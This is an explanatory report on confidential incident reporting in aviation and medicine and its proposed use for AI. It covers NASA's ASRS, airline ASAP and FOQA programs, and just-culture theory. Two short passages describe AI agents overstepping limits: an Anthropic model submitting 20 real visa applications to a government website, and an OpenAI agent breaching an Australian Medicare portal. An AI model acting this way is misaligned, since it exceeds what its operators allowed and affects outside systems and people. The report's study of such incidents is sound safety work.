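# Confidential Incident Reporting for AI: Lessons from Aviation, Medicine and Cybersecurity

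## What confidential incident reporting is and why it is proposed for AI

Confidential incident reporting collects accounts of failures and close calls from the people who were there, so that others can learn from them. A pilot, nurse or engineer sends a report to a receiving body, an organization that collects and analyses such reports. The receiving body knows who wrote the report but tells nobody else. Before publishing any lessons, it de-identifies the report by removing whatever could reveal the people or organizations in it. Some systems also promise the author protection from certain penalties. American aviation has had such a system since 1976, and other hazardous industries have built their own. Several researchers and policy groups now want one for the companies that develop and use AI.

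Confidential reporting addresses the problem that the person who saw a failure often knows the most about it and has the most to lose by describing it. *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005) describes a case in an intensive care unit where someone connected oxygen tubing to a patient's intravenous line, which let air into the bloodstream. The connectors looked alike, the tubing was hanging loose after an earlier treatment, and the lights were dim. The person who made the connection could best explain how it happened, but could also lose a job or a license over it.

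*Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) found that medical staff hold back from reporting because they fear reprisals, fear getting colleagues into trouble, don't want the extra work, and doubt that anything will come of it. The paper cites estimates that range from 50% to 96% for the underreporting of harm in medicine. Companies have similar reasons to stay silent. A candid report about an AI failure may set out what broke, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

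### Incidents, near misses and adverse events

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. In medicine, an "adverse event" is harm that follows treatment or the use of a product, whether or not either one caused it. For example, a stroke a week after a patient starts a new drug is an adverse event even if it would have happened without the drug.

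The field uses these terms much less consistently than this. Barach and Small reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and found no universally accepted definitions, and even the World Health Organization (WHO) has changed its own. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug and, by luck, the patient is unharmed. Under Leape and Abookire's 2005 definition for WHO, this is a near miss because only chance kept a serious error from causing harm. In the glossary of WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), a near miss is an incident that never reached the patient, so this event doesn't count. The definition of "adverse event" changed too, from one that included unpreventable injuries to one that covers only preventable harm. Two identical hospitals could therefore publish quite different totals if they used different definitions.

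Writers on AI disagree over whether harm should define an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts an event as an incident if it harmed someone or could have. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, released in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, instead defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

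One of the cases Hoefer describes shows how the two approaches differ. An Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. The department processed none of them. This was an incident if crossing a limit is enough, but if an incident must affect someone, it was a near miss at most and perhaps only a nuisance.

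### Four separate choices

Anyone who sets up an incident reporting system has at least four largely independent decisions to make.

**Confidential or anonymous.** Only the receiving body knows who filed a confidential report, while an anonymous report hides the reporter's identity from that body too. Analysts cannot call an anonymous reporter with questions, the report may be less reliable, and in a small team the details can still reveal who wrote it. Of the 12 systems that Barach and Small tabulated, ten were confidential, including the Aviation Safety Reporting System that NASA runs for American aviation. Their table marks PRISMA, a system for petrochemical and steel plants, as accepting anonymous reports. They thought anonymity might be worthwhile despite these drawbacks in a system's early years, until people trust it.

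Some incident reporting is voluntary, and some is required by law. Reports to NASA are voluntary, but American medical device manufacturers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Mandates generally cover severe harm, as Wei and Heim note, so near misses are left to voluntary reporting. Mandatory reports can still be confidential, as British Airways' internal air safety reports were. Barach and Small suggest that all reporting is voluntary to some extent, which seems right for any event with a single witness.

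**Reports can come from individuals or organizations.** Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can all report to NASA's system as individuals, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The device manufacturer reports as a company, as do the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information about model vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Individuals fear for their careers, while companies fear lawsuits, regulators and competitors, so protecting one does little for the other. For example, a law that keeps a company's report out of court would not stop the company from firing the engineer who drafted it.

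**Learning or enforcement.** An incident reporting system can aim to find out what goes wrong or to hold someone responsible for it. Wei and Heim found that systems that try to do both are rare, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. NASA's system is for learning, and it helps that NASA does not regulate airlines. State laws that make companies report data breaches to attorneys general lean toward enforcement. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that such laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful once they knew they would have to report. If that explanation is right, the laws worked through deterrence rather than through learning from the reports.

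NASA's reporting system, the best-known example, is confidential and voluntary, takes reports from individuals, and is meant for learning, so people can mistakenly assume that these four features must go together. This confusion already appears in the AI debate. The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" for formal notices to a government, which are usually compulsory, and would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. Both proposals would have developers share information about near misses, but through very different institutions.

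### The case for near misses, and a doubt about it

Near misses are worth collecting mainly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Barach and Small estimate that near misses are 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events. That wide range warrants caution because it probably reflects differing definitions as much as differing hospitals, but even the low end gives analysts three near misses to study for every adverse event.

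Information about near misses is also easier to get. Because nobody was hurt, there is less to sue over and people feel less guilt about reporting what happened. Investigators are less prone to hindsight bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. A near miss also includes a recovery, which an accident lacks, so designers can study how a person or system caught the error. The psychologist James Reason called such events "free lessons". In *Human error*, Reason (2000) warned that without them an organization cannot know "where the 'edge' is until we fall over it".

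This reasoning assumes, as Barach and Small state openly, that near misses and real harm follow from the same patterns of causes and differ only in whether a recovery occurs. The objection is that minor and major events can have different causes. A hospital might collect a thousand reports of late doses, fix its medication schedule, and learn nothing about tubing connectors that fit where they should not. A falling count of small errors could even reassure managers while the conditions for a disaster stay unchanged.

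Barach and Small avoid the objection, in a sense, by defining a near miss as an event indistinguishable from an adverse event in everything but its outcome. For such events, the premise is close to true by definition. Whether reported events fit this definition is an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the kind of failure. Wei and Heim cite research from 1999 for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (2022) is more guarded about health care, presenting the idea that learning from near misses prevents harm as a belief and noting that the field's several definitions often differ in what they mean in practice.

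A near miss, such as a wrong connection that a colleague spots in time, is good evidence about accidents that would develop in the same way, but the raw number of near misses doesn't reliably indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

### The reporting cycle

Reporting an incident is one step in a longer process, and each of the other steps can fail separately. The oxygen tubing case illustrates this process.

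1. **Notice.** Someone has to recognize that something went wrong. Air in a patient's bloodstream is hard to overlook. A wrong connection that a colleague spots and undoes within seconds is easy to forget by the end of the shift.
2. **Report.** The witness writes an account, and it has to leave the building. If it stays inside, Leape and Abookire warn, the hospital may settle for a rule that staff label all tubing, which they call a weak and cumbersome solution, and other hospitals hear nothing.
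3. **Protect.** The receiving body removes identifying details, and whatever rules shield the author from punishment take effect. Authors have to believe in this step before they will take the one before it.
4. **Analyse.** Specialists set the report beside similar ones. A single case looks like a tired nurse in a dark room, whereas twenty cases from twenty hospitals point to the connectors.
5. **Warn.** The receiving body tells everyone who runs the same risk. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organization, did this with concentrated potassium chloride, which can kill if someone injects it by mistake. Its bulletin was among the first to urge hospitals to take the drug off their wards.
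6. **Change.** Somebody with the power to do so removes the hazard, for example by requiring manufacturers to make connectors that physically do not fit together.
7. **Check.** Somebody goes back later to see whether hospitals bought the new connectors and whether the wrong connections stopped.

Reporting systems tend to be better at the early steps than the later ones. Leape and Abookire state that reporting does not improve safety in itself and that the response matters more. Fifteen years later, the WHO's 2020 guidance described the experience in health care as disappointing. Many health systems had become reasonably good at spotting trends and new hazards, but they struggled to turn reports into action. They relied on alerts, new guidelines and one-off training, which other high-risk fields have found to be relatively weak remedies. A large number of reports shows little more than that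 people are willing to write them.

### Why AI, and why now

Proposals to use this method for AI came before the events that made them urgent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a system for developers and users to report problems that appear after release, and cited NASA's confidential reports as one way to encourage candor. It used the medical term "adverse event reporting" for what transport regulators call incident reporting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommended that organizations using AI in their own work provide easy ways to report near misses and protected ways to raise concerns.

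The idea gained support in 2026, when AI agents entered outside organizations' computer systems during tests and the public depended largely on AI companies for the facts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. It adds that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. In response, GovAI's brief called for mandatory reports and independent investigations. To encourage early and candid reporting, it also called for trials of safe harbors, which are legal provisions that protect those who meet their conditions from a specified kind of liability.

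Wei and Heim, who are sympathetic to incident reporting, say it is unclear whether the aviation model suits AI. They note that American railroads tried a close copy of NASA's system and few companies joined. NASA receives its reports from licensed professionals in one industry and has no power over the airlines. An AI version would need its own equivalent of NASA, and a reason for an engineer or a company to tell that body about a failure nobody else has noticed.

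## Aviation: reports to NASA, airline programs and flight data

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, while descending through cloud toward Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were still 44 miles out, and they took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for the last part of the approach. The minimum where they were was 3,400 feet. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the captain saw that figure on the chart, but the crew discussed it and concluded that the clearance overrode it.

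Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They missed the mountain, landed normally and realized only afterwards how low they had been. United investigated and sent its pilots a notice telling them that after the words "cleared for the approach" they were generally on their own. No channel existed for passing the warning to other airlines, and nobody sent it to TWA. NASA's anniversary newsletter, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), traces the agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this failure.

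That account is true but omits what the FAA already knew. United had spoken to the FAA's controllers at Dulles, who had agreed to give this clearance later, at about 30 miles, and to watch the flights on radar when they had time. The agreement may not have covered TWA's flights, but a controller cleared TWA's crew at 44 miles and then stopped monitoring them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, also found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood the terminology differently, and had not resolved the problem. The FAA considers a cockpit alarm that warns of approaching ground the most significant change after the crash, and the NTSB thought such an alarm would have prevented the accident. A reporting system could have brought United's warning to TWA, but it could not have made the FAA fix wording that it already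 knew was confusing.

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

The FAA started its own reporting program within five months of the crash. The *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) waived discipline for everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct. But the reports went to FAA headquarters, and the form had a space for a name and signature and a box for requesting anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

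Most aviation organizations opposed the program. Eisenbraun's legal history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), traces part of their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. Pilots' groups had helped gather the data and believed the FAA then manipulated some of it and left some out. They also saw little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

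The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power over pilots, and researchers at its Ames center in California were already studying human error in flight. The organizations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after winning two more changes, which kept airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. ASRS opened on April 15, 1976, and reporting rose about tenfold. Its designers had planned for 2,000 reports a year, but by 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000.

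The FAA had already offered immunity on much the same terms in 1975, so immunity alone cannot explain the jump. NASA's arrival changed who read the reports, made the promise of anonymity more credible, and won the support of the unions and pilots' associations. These changes happened at the same time, so the before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed. Linda Connell of NASA Ames told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that naming NASA as the recipient instead of an unspecified "third party" helped.

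Some evidence also suggests that immunity was necessary, even if it wasn't enough. Between 1968 and 1971, the FAA ran a program for reporting near collisions. According to Eisenbraun, the agency withdrew the program's immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and it eventually abandoned the program.

The FAA came close to repeating this with ASRS. In March 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that the agency would end the immunity. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not pursue another 116 because of the immunity. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the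 FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had reported the event.

The two sides compromised. The FAA would protect only the person who filed, and only if that person had no earlier violation. The agency could still finish its investigation and record a finding. In return, it added a ban on using the reports for enforcement to federal regulations. Critics of Bond's original plan had feared that people would stop reporting without immunity. Reporting kept growing under the compromise, perhaps in part because each crew member now had to file a separate report to be protected. Eisenbraun had expected this effect. Some of the later growth may therefore reflect the incentive to file rather than a greater willingness to share lessons.

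### From a misheard clearance to a published lesson

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's license, describes filing one of these reports. Accascina was flying in California near Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a very busy airport, which pilots may enter only with explicit permission. Another transmission on the same frequency drowned out the part of a controller's instruction that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina heard permission, clipped the corner of the zone, and later reported it to NASA, but nothing else happened.

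To report an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot fills in a form with a narrative and, in an identification strip at the top, a name and contact details. More than 99% of reports now arrive electronically. NASA stamps each with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can follow an account of a garbled radio call without having the terms explained.

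NASA's analysts first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the author's name still attached, and tells the FAA about both. An airspace violation is neither a crime nor an accident. Eisenbraun noted that the analysts don't screen for breaches of FAA regulations, so they would treat clipping a corner of the airspace as a possible hazard, not an offense. If the controller also filed a report, they would combine the two into one record with both the pilot's and the controller's side of the conversation.

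NASA records basic categories, such as the type of event, for every report but fully analyzes only some. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes this selection as subjective. NASA might not fully analyze a brief incursion with no other aircraft nearby. If it did, an analyst could telephone the pilot to clarify the account, for example by asking whether the pilot had repeated the clearance back to the controller. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed such a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters.

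Next, NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts de-identify the rest of the report, and NASA destroys the original once the coded record is in the database. The report is therefore confidential while analysts may still need to question the pilot, and then becomes anonymous even to NASA. The drawback is that a researcher who spots a pattern two years later can't call the pilots back. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

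If a report points to a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA alerts the organization responsible. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. An alert about the Gipper navigation beacon led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern. NASA also puts de-identified records in a public database, which people have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006.

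CALLBACK, a free monthly newsletter that NASA has published since 1979, reprints extracts from reports in the pilots' own words. The August 2026 issue, NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), includes a case similar to Accascina's. A private pilot flying up the California coast called air traffic control at least four times and got no answer. The pilot descended to pass under the outer ring of the controlled zone around Monterey, then turned to stay within gliding distance of land and strayed half a mile into the zone's core for about a minute. A radar track would show the incursion but not the causes given in the report, which are the pilot's own loss of awareness and choice of route, and poor radio reception south of Carmel that the pilot had noticed for years. The pilot suggests putting a transceiver on a ridge there.

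The same issue contains a controller's plea about one of the approaches to Teterboro airport in New Jersey, where small aircraft not under air traffic control can legally cross the path of jets coming in to land. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller writes. NASA can publish the report and send an alert, but it can't order anyone to redesign the airspace. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS deliberately does not monitor or demand corrective action, because even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. The argument is reasonable, but the FAA can still know about a hazard for years without removing it, which is the weakness the NTSB found when it investigated the TWA crash.

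### What the immunity covers

Two separate protections apply to someone like Accascina, and people often run them together. The first is the ban on using reports for enforcement. Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a criminal offense. The second is a waiver of penalties, for cases in which the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current circular. The FAA will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

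1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an FAA action that disclosed a lack of qualification or competency.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

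The pilot uses the returned identification strip to prove the fourth condition. The strip shows that the pilot filed a report on that event, so the FAA never has to see the report.

Accascina's case easily fits the terms, but small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the pilot had heard "remain clear" correctly and cut the corner anyway to save time, the violation would have been deliberate, and the FAA could have imposed a penalty if a controller had reported it. The FAA still could not have used the pilot's own report, because the shortcut would have been neither a crime nor an accident. The system protects people who report accidents much less than people who report near misses. If the aircraft had collided with another one inside the zone, the pilot would have lost both protections, and NASA would have forwarded the report with the name attached.

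The 10-day limit creates a harder case when a pilot sincerely believes they had the clearance right. The pilot may not learn of a mistake until the FAA gets in touch three weeks later. The pilot could argue that the clock started only then, but the FAA could answer that the pilot should have noticed sooner, and the burden of proof lies with the pilot. It is therefore safer to file after any doubtful moment. NASA encourages this, and ended its anniversary newsletter with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" Bond had called much the same habit an abuse in 1979. A body that wants to learn can tolerate many unnecessary reports, but an enforcement agency sees each one as a possible way to avoid a penalty.

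Even when all four conditions hold, the immunity is limited. The FAA can still investigate and record a finding of violation, which disqualifies the pilot from the waiver for the next five years. The waiver covers fines and suspensions but does not mention revocation, the permanent loss of a certificate. It binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an employer from firing the pilot or a passenger from suing. It also excludes air traffic controllers who are covered by a separate program. Unlike the ban on using reports, which is a regulation, the waiver is agency policy, set out in a circular that by its own terms does not have the force of law.

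### What the numbers can and cannot show

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, including 11,992 in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots wrote 48% of the June reports, flight attendants 17%, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and mechanics about 2% (289 reports). The system costs about $3 million a year to run, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing. The *Supporting Statement* also estimates intake at up to 126,000 reports a year, which works out to roughly $24 per report.

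These totals are a poor measure of danger. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. The share filed by controllers also fell, from 44.5% in an early analysis that Eisenbraun cites to under 4% in June 2026. This is more likely because controllers now have their own reporting program than because they make or see far fewer mistakes.

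NASA warns users that pilots in one area may report more near collisions than pilots in another simply because more of them know about ASRS. Nobody has measured these biases, and NASA doesn't verify the reports. The agency argues that the number of reports about a type of event still sets a lower limit on how often it occurs. This holds only if the accounts are accurate and analysts have merged reports of the same event. The database is also selective, because it contains only the reports that analysts chose to analyze in full. Researchers can use it to study how pilots mishear clearances, but not to measure how often they do.

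The number of alerts has not grown as fast as the number of reports. In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins, about one for every 11 reports, according to an early summary titled *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins. In June 2026, NASA issued 35 alerts, or one for every 343 reports. Duplicate reports may explain part of the difference, because a single alert can cover dozens of reports about the same taxiway. NASA may also have become more selective. Either way, the roughly 25-fold growth in monthly reports since that first quarter does not show that the program removes more hazards.

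### Airline programs put the regulator in the room

Most reports now reach NASA through airlines rather than directly from the people who wrote them. In the 2025 filing, NASA expected airlines to forward 107,100 of the 126,000 annual ASRS reports, or 85%. People first file these reports with the airlines' own programs, and the airlines send selected parts to NASA electronically.

The main airline reporting program is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994. By March 2025, 262 operators had 767 programs between them, because pilots, mechanics and other groups of staff often have separate ones. An employee sends a report to the company's program, and a committee with one member each from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews it. The committee tries to reach a consensus on whether to accept the report and what should follow, such as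 extra training for the pilot or a change to a company procedure. If the committee accepts the report, the employee is protected from FAA action against their certificate. The program does not accept reports of crimes or of intentional disregard for safety.

NASA's ASRS keeps the regulator away from the reports, while ASAP gives it a seat on the committee that reads them. Pilots shunned the FAA's program in 1975, yet pilots at hundreds of companies now report to committees with an FAA member. The change is probably due in part to the union's seat, which gives someone the pilots chose a part in every decision, and to the agreement the three parties sign, which sets the rules in advance. In the program that pilots rejected in 1975, the regulator alone received the reports and decided what to do with them, so that experience doesn't prove that a regulator must never see a report.

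A company program can also act on what it learns. ACSF's *ASAP Case Studies for November 2025* (2025), from a safety foundation for charter operators, describes a crew who may have followed a clearance meant for another aircraft. They had repeated the instruction over the radio and nobody had corrected them. The other aircraft's crew later told another controller that nobody had cleared them to 33,000 feet. The foundation advised its members that a controller's silence does not prove that an instruction was meant for them. An airline that received several such reports could add this point to its next round of training, which NASA can't do.

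NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from the early 2000s that argues for confidential reporting, lists the weaknesses of what it calls closed systems. Fear of liability can distort an internal investigation, employees may hold back, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. Most importantly, other airlines can't learn from a lesson that stays inside one airline, as happened with United's notice in 1974. Airlines now forward their reports to NASA partly to address this last problem, but forwarding doesn't restore information that employees or the company left out.

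Small programs also face a statistical problem. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, fewer than four per member. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation offers several possible explanations, including milder weather, safer flying and less reporting. The counts alone can't show which explanation is correct, or whether the decline is good or bad news.

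### Flight recorders and pooled data

All these programs depend on someone noticing an event and deciding to report it. The United crew realized their mistake only when they reviewed the approach after landing, and without that review they would not have known there was anything to report.

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) fills that gap. An airline regularly downloads data from its aircraft's recorders, and software flags flights that exceeded a set limit, such as a maximum descent rate near the ground. FOQA covers routine flights, including those the crew thought went well. Airlines usually let only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, match a flagged flight to its crew. The gatekeeper can then call the crew and ask what happened, much as NASA's analysts do with people who file reports.

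Unlike the ASRS waiver, the legal protection for FOQA covers companies as well as individuals. As the Department of Transportation summarizes the rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In exchange, participating airlines must give the FAA aggregate data so it can follow safety trends. An airline would be reluctant to record its pilots' every deviation if the regulator could use the recordings to impose fines.

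A single airline may still see too few events to recognize a pattern. If its crews descend too early at a particular airport twice a year, it may blame the crews. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), which the FAA launched in 2007, combines ASAP reports and FOQA data from many airlines, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, analyzes them. If a dozen airlines each have two early descents at the same airport, the cause is more likely to be the chart or the clearance. Airlines can also compare their own rates with the group's without learning which competitor had which events.

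| Program | Where the information comes from | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | People throughout aviation, directly or through an airline | Why people acted as they did | Events that nobody noticed, and true rates |
| ASAP | Employees of one company | Local detail, and a committee that can act on it | Similar events at other companies |
| FOQA | Recorders on an airline's aircraft | Unnoticed events, and how often they occur | What the crew heard, believed or intended |
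| ASIAS | ASAP and FOQA data from many airlines | Patterns too rare for one airline to see | Operators that do not contribute data |

An early descent like the one at Dulles shows how the programs complement each other. FOQA could flag United's flight even if its crew never realized they had been too low, but the recording would not show that they had misunderstood "cleared for the approach". The crew could explain that in an ASAP report. ASIAS could then show whether crews at other airlines were making the same mistake, and ASRS could warn pilots who don't work for an airline.

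Collecting more flight data does not always make up for lacking another kind of data. Flight recorders, however many airliners carried them, would not have captured the half-second of overlapping speech that sent Accascina into the wrong airspace. Private pilots generally have no company program, no union representative and no one downloading their flight data, so a report to NASA is still their main way to tell the rest of aviation what happened.

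## Just culture: which errors go unpunished and who decides

The FAA's waiver covers only pilots who break a rule by accident. This is an example of what safety specialists call a just culture, in which an organization punishes recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing but not honest errors. Reason (1997) argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that people will report their own mistakes only if they trust the organization to treat them fairly and know roughly what it will punish.

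In a no-blame culture, by contrast, nobody is punished, whatever they did. Reason rejected this because staff would find a blanket amnesty neither credible nor fair. They usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and are often the first people those colleagues endanger. British Airways took the middle course, telling its pilots that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident unless they had taken a risk that, "in the Company's opinion", no reasonably prudent employee with their training and experience would have taken.

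### Reason's questions

Reason turned the idea into a series of questions. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, and an investigator asks the questions about each one separately.

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorized drug? This makes the act much more culpable, although a medical reason counts in the person's favor. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard an altitude, and the aircraft came within little more than 200 feet of the ground. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorized drugs that cause drowsiness.
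3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking a good procedure may be reckless. If the procedure was unworkable, Reason calls the act a system-induced violation and puts most of the responsibility on the organization.
4. Would a competent peer have done the same? Reason took this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone with similar qualifications in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew then. If the peer would probably have acted the same way, the error is blameless, though someone with a history of such errors may need retraining or a different job.
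5. If a peer would have acted differently, did poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the error? If not, the person may have been negligent.

The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London would fail the fourth question, because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But the technician was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so under the fifth question most of the responsibility shifts to the railway. Reason estimated, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. His questions do not settle cases of possible negligence or possible recklessness.

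### Marx's three kinds of behavior

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, uses a simpler scheme, which he described in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007).

| Behavior | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Drifting over the speed limit without noticing | Learn from the error and improve the system |
| At-risk behavior | Skipping an identity check because the nurse knows the patient | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
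| Reckless behavior | Driving drunk | Punish |

At-risk behavior is the important addition, because it covers people who knowingly break a rule but don't think doing so is dangerous. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001) gives the example of a hospital worker who draws blood from a patient annoyed by the bright lights. The rules require labeling the tubes at the bedside, but the worker turns off the lights to let the patient rest and labels them at the nurses' station, where another patient's tube gets mixed in. The patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion.

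If the hospital punished every deliberate violation, the worker in Marx's example would probably have claimed to have followed the procedure and to have no idea how the mix-up happened. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, so a rule that protects only inadvertent violations can hide a large share of the causes. The FAA's waiver has this weakness, although the separate ban on using NASA reports for enforcement reduces it.

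Marx also wants organizations to judge people's choices and ignore outcomes. A Dallas hospital once gave nurses penalty points for medication errors based on the harm done. An error that did no harm added 5 points, one that killed the patient added 70, and a total of 55 could get a nurse fired. A careful nurse could therefore lose the job over one fatal slip, even though a drunk nurse whose error did no harm could keep it.

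Marx's scheme still lets local habit partly decide what counts as reckless. He estimated that doctors on their rounds cleaned their hands only about half as often as the guidelines required, and hospitals tolerated this. A hospital can declare such a shortcut reckless, but it then has to act every time someone takes it, or staff will conclude that the hospital doesn't mean it.

### Why good teams can have worse numbers

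How managers treat mistakes also changes how many come to light. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organizations learn, found this by accident in 1996. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her study of eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for medication errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their teams and expected better-led units to have fewer errors.

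Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Rates across the units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and that ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. A nurse in one of the more punitive units told Edmondson's team, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad," according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*.

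Edmondson concluded that a unit's error count depends both on how many errors its staff make and on how willing they are to reveal them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reveals 15, while another makes 40 and reveals 8. The second unit makes twice as many errors, but its count is about half as high. A hospital that rewarded managers for low counts would reward the second unit's manager.

Two details support this explanation. The link with coaching was strong for errors known only from voluntary reports (0.79) and weaker for those that chart reviewers also found (0.31, not statistically significant). Drug reactions that involved no error were unrelated to leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units simply had sicker patients. But the sample was only eight units, and Edmondson could not separate how often people made errors from how often they found them, so the study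 doesn't show whether well-led teams make fewer errors.

### Dekker's objection

Reason and Marx both assume that a fair investigator can tell which acts are culpable. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just culture* (2008) that the more important question is who gets to decide. He holds that no act is culpable in itself. People judge it culpable afterwards, and each of Reason's questions requires another judgment, such as whether a procedure was "workable" or a worker's training "deficient". Even the word "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong.

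The people who decide whether an error should be punished usually know its outcome, so they are prone to hindsight bias. They may also have a stake in the decision. A regulator that oversaw a company badly may prefer to see one employee prosecuted, and British Airways reserved the right to decide for itself which errors to punish. A 2003 EU directive required governments not to prosecute people for incidents they had reported unless they were grossly negligent, but left those governments' own courts to decide what counted as gross negligence.

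Dekker cites a 50% fall in incident reports after the Netherlands prosecuted air traffic controllers over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors won access to a cockpit voice recording after a fatal crash, and pilots began disabling their recorders. In both cases, a decision by people outside the industry undid promises the industry had made, though these are individual cases rather than controlled comparisons.

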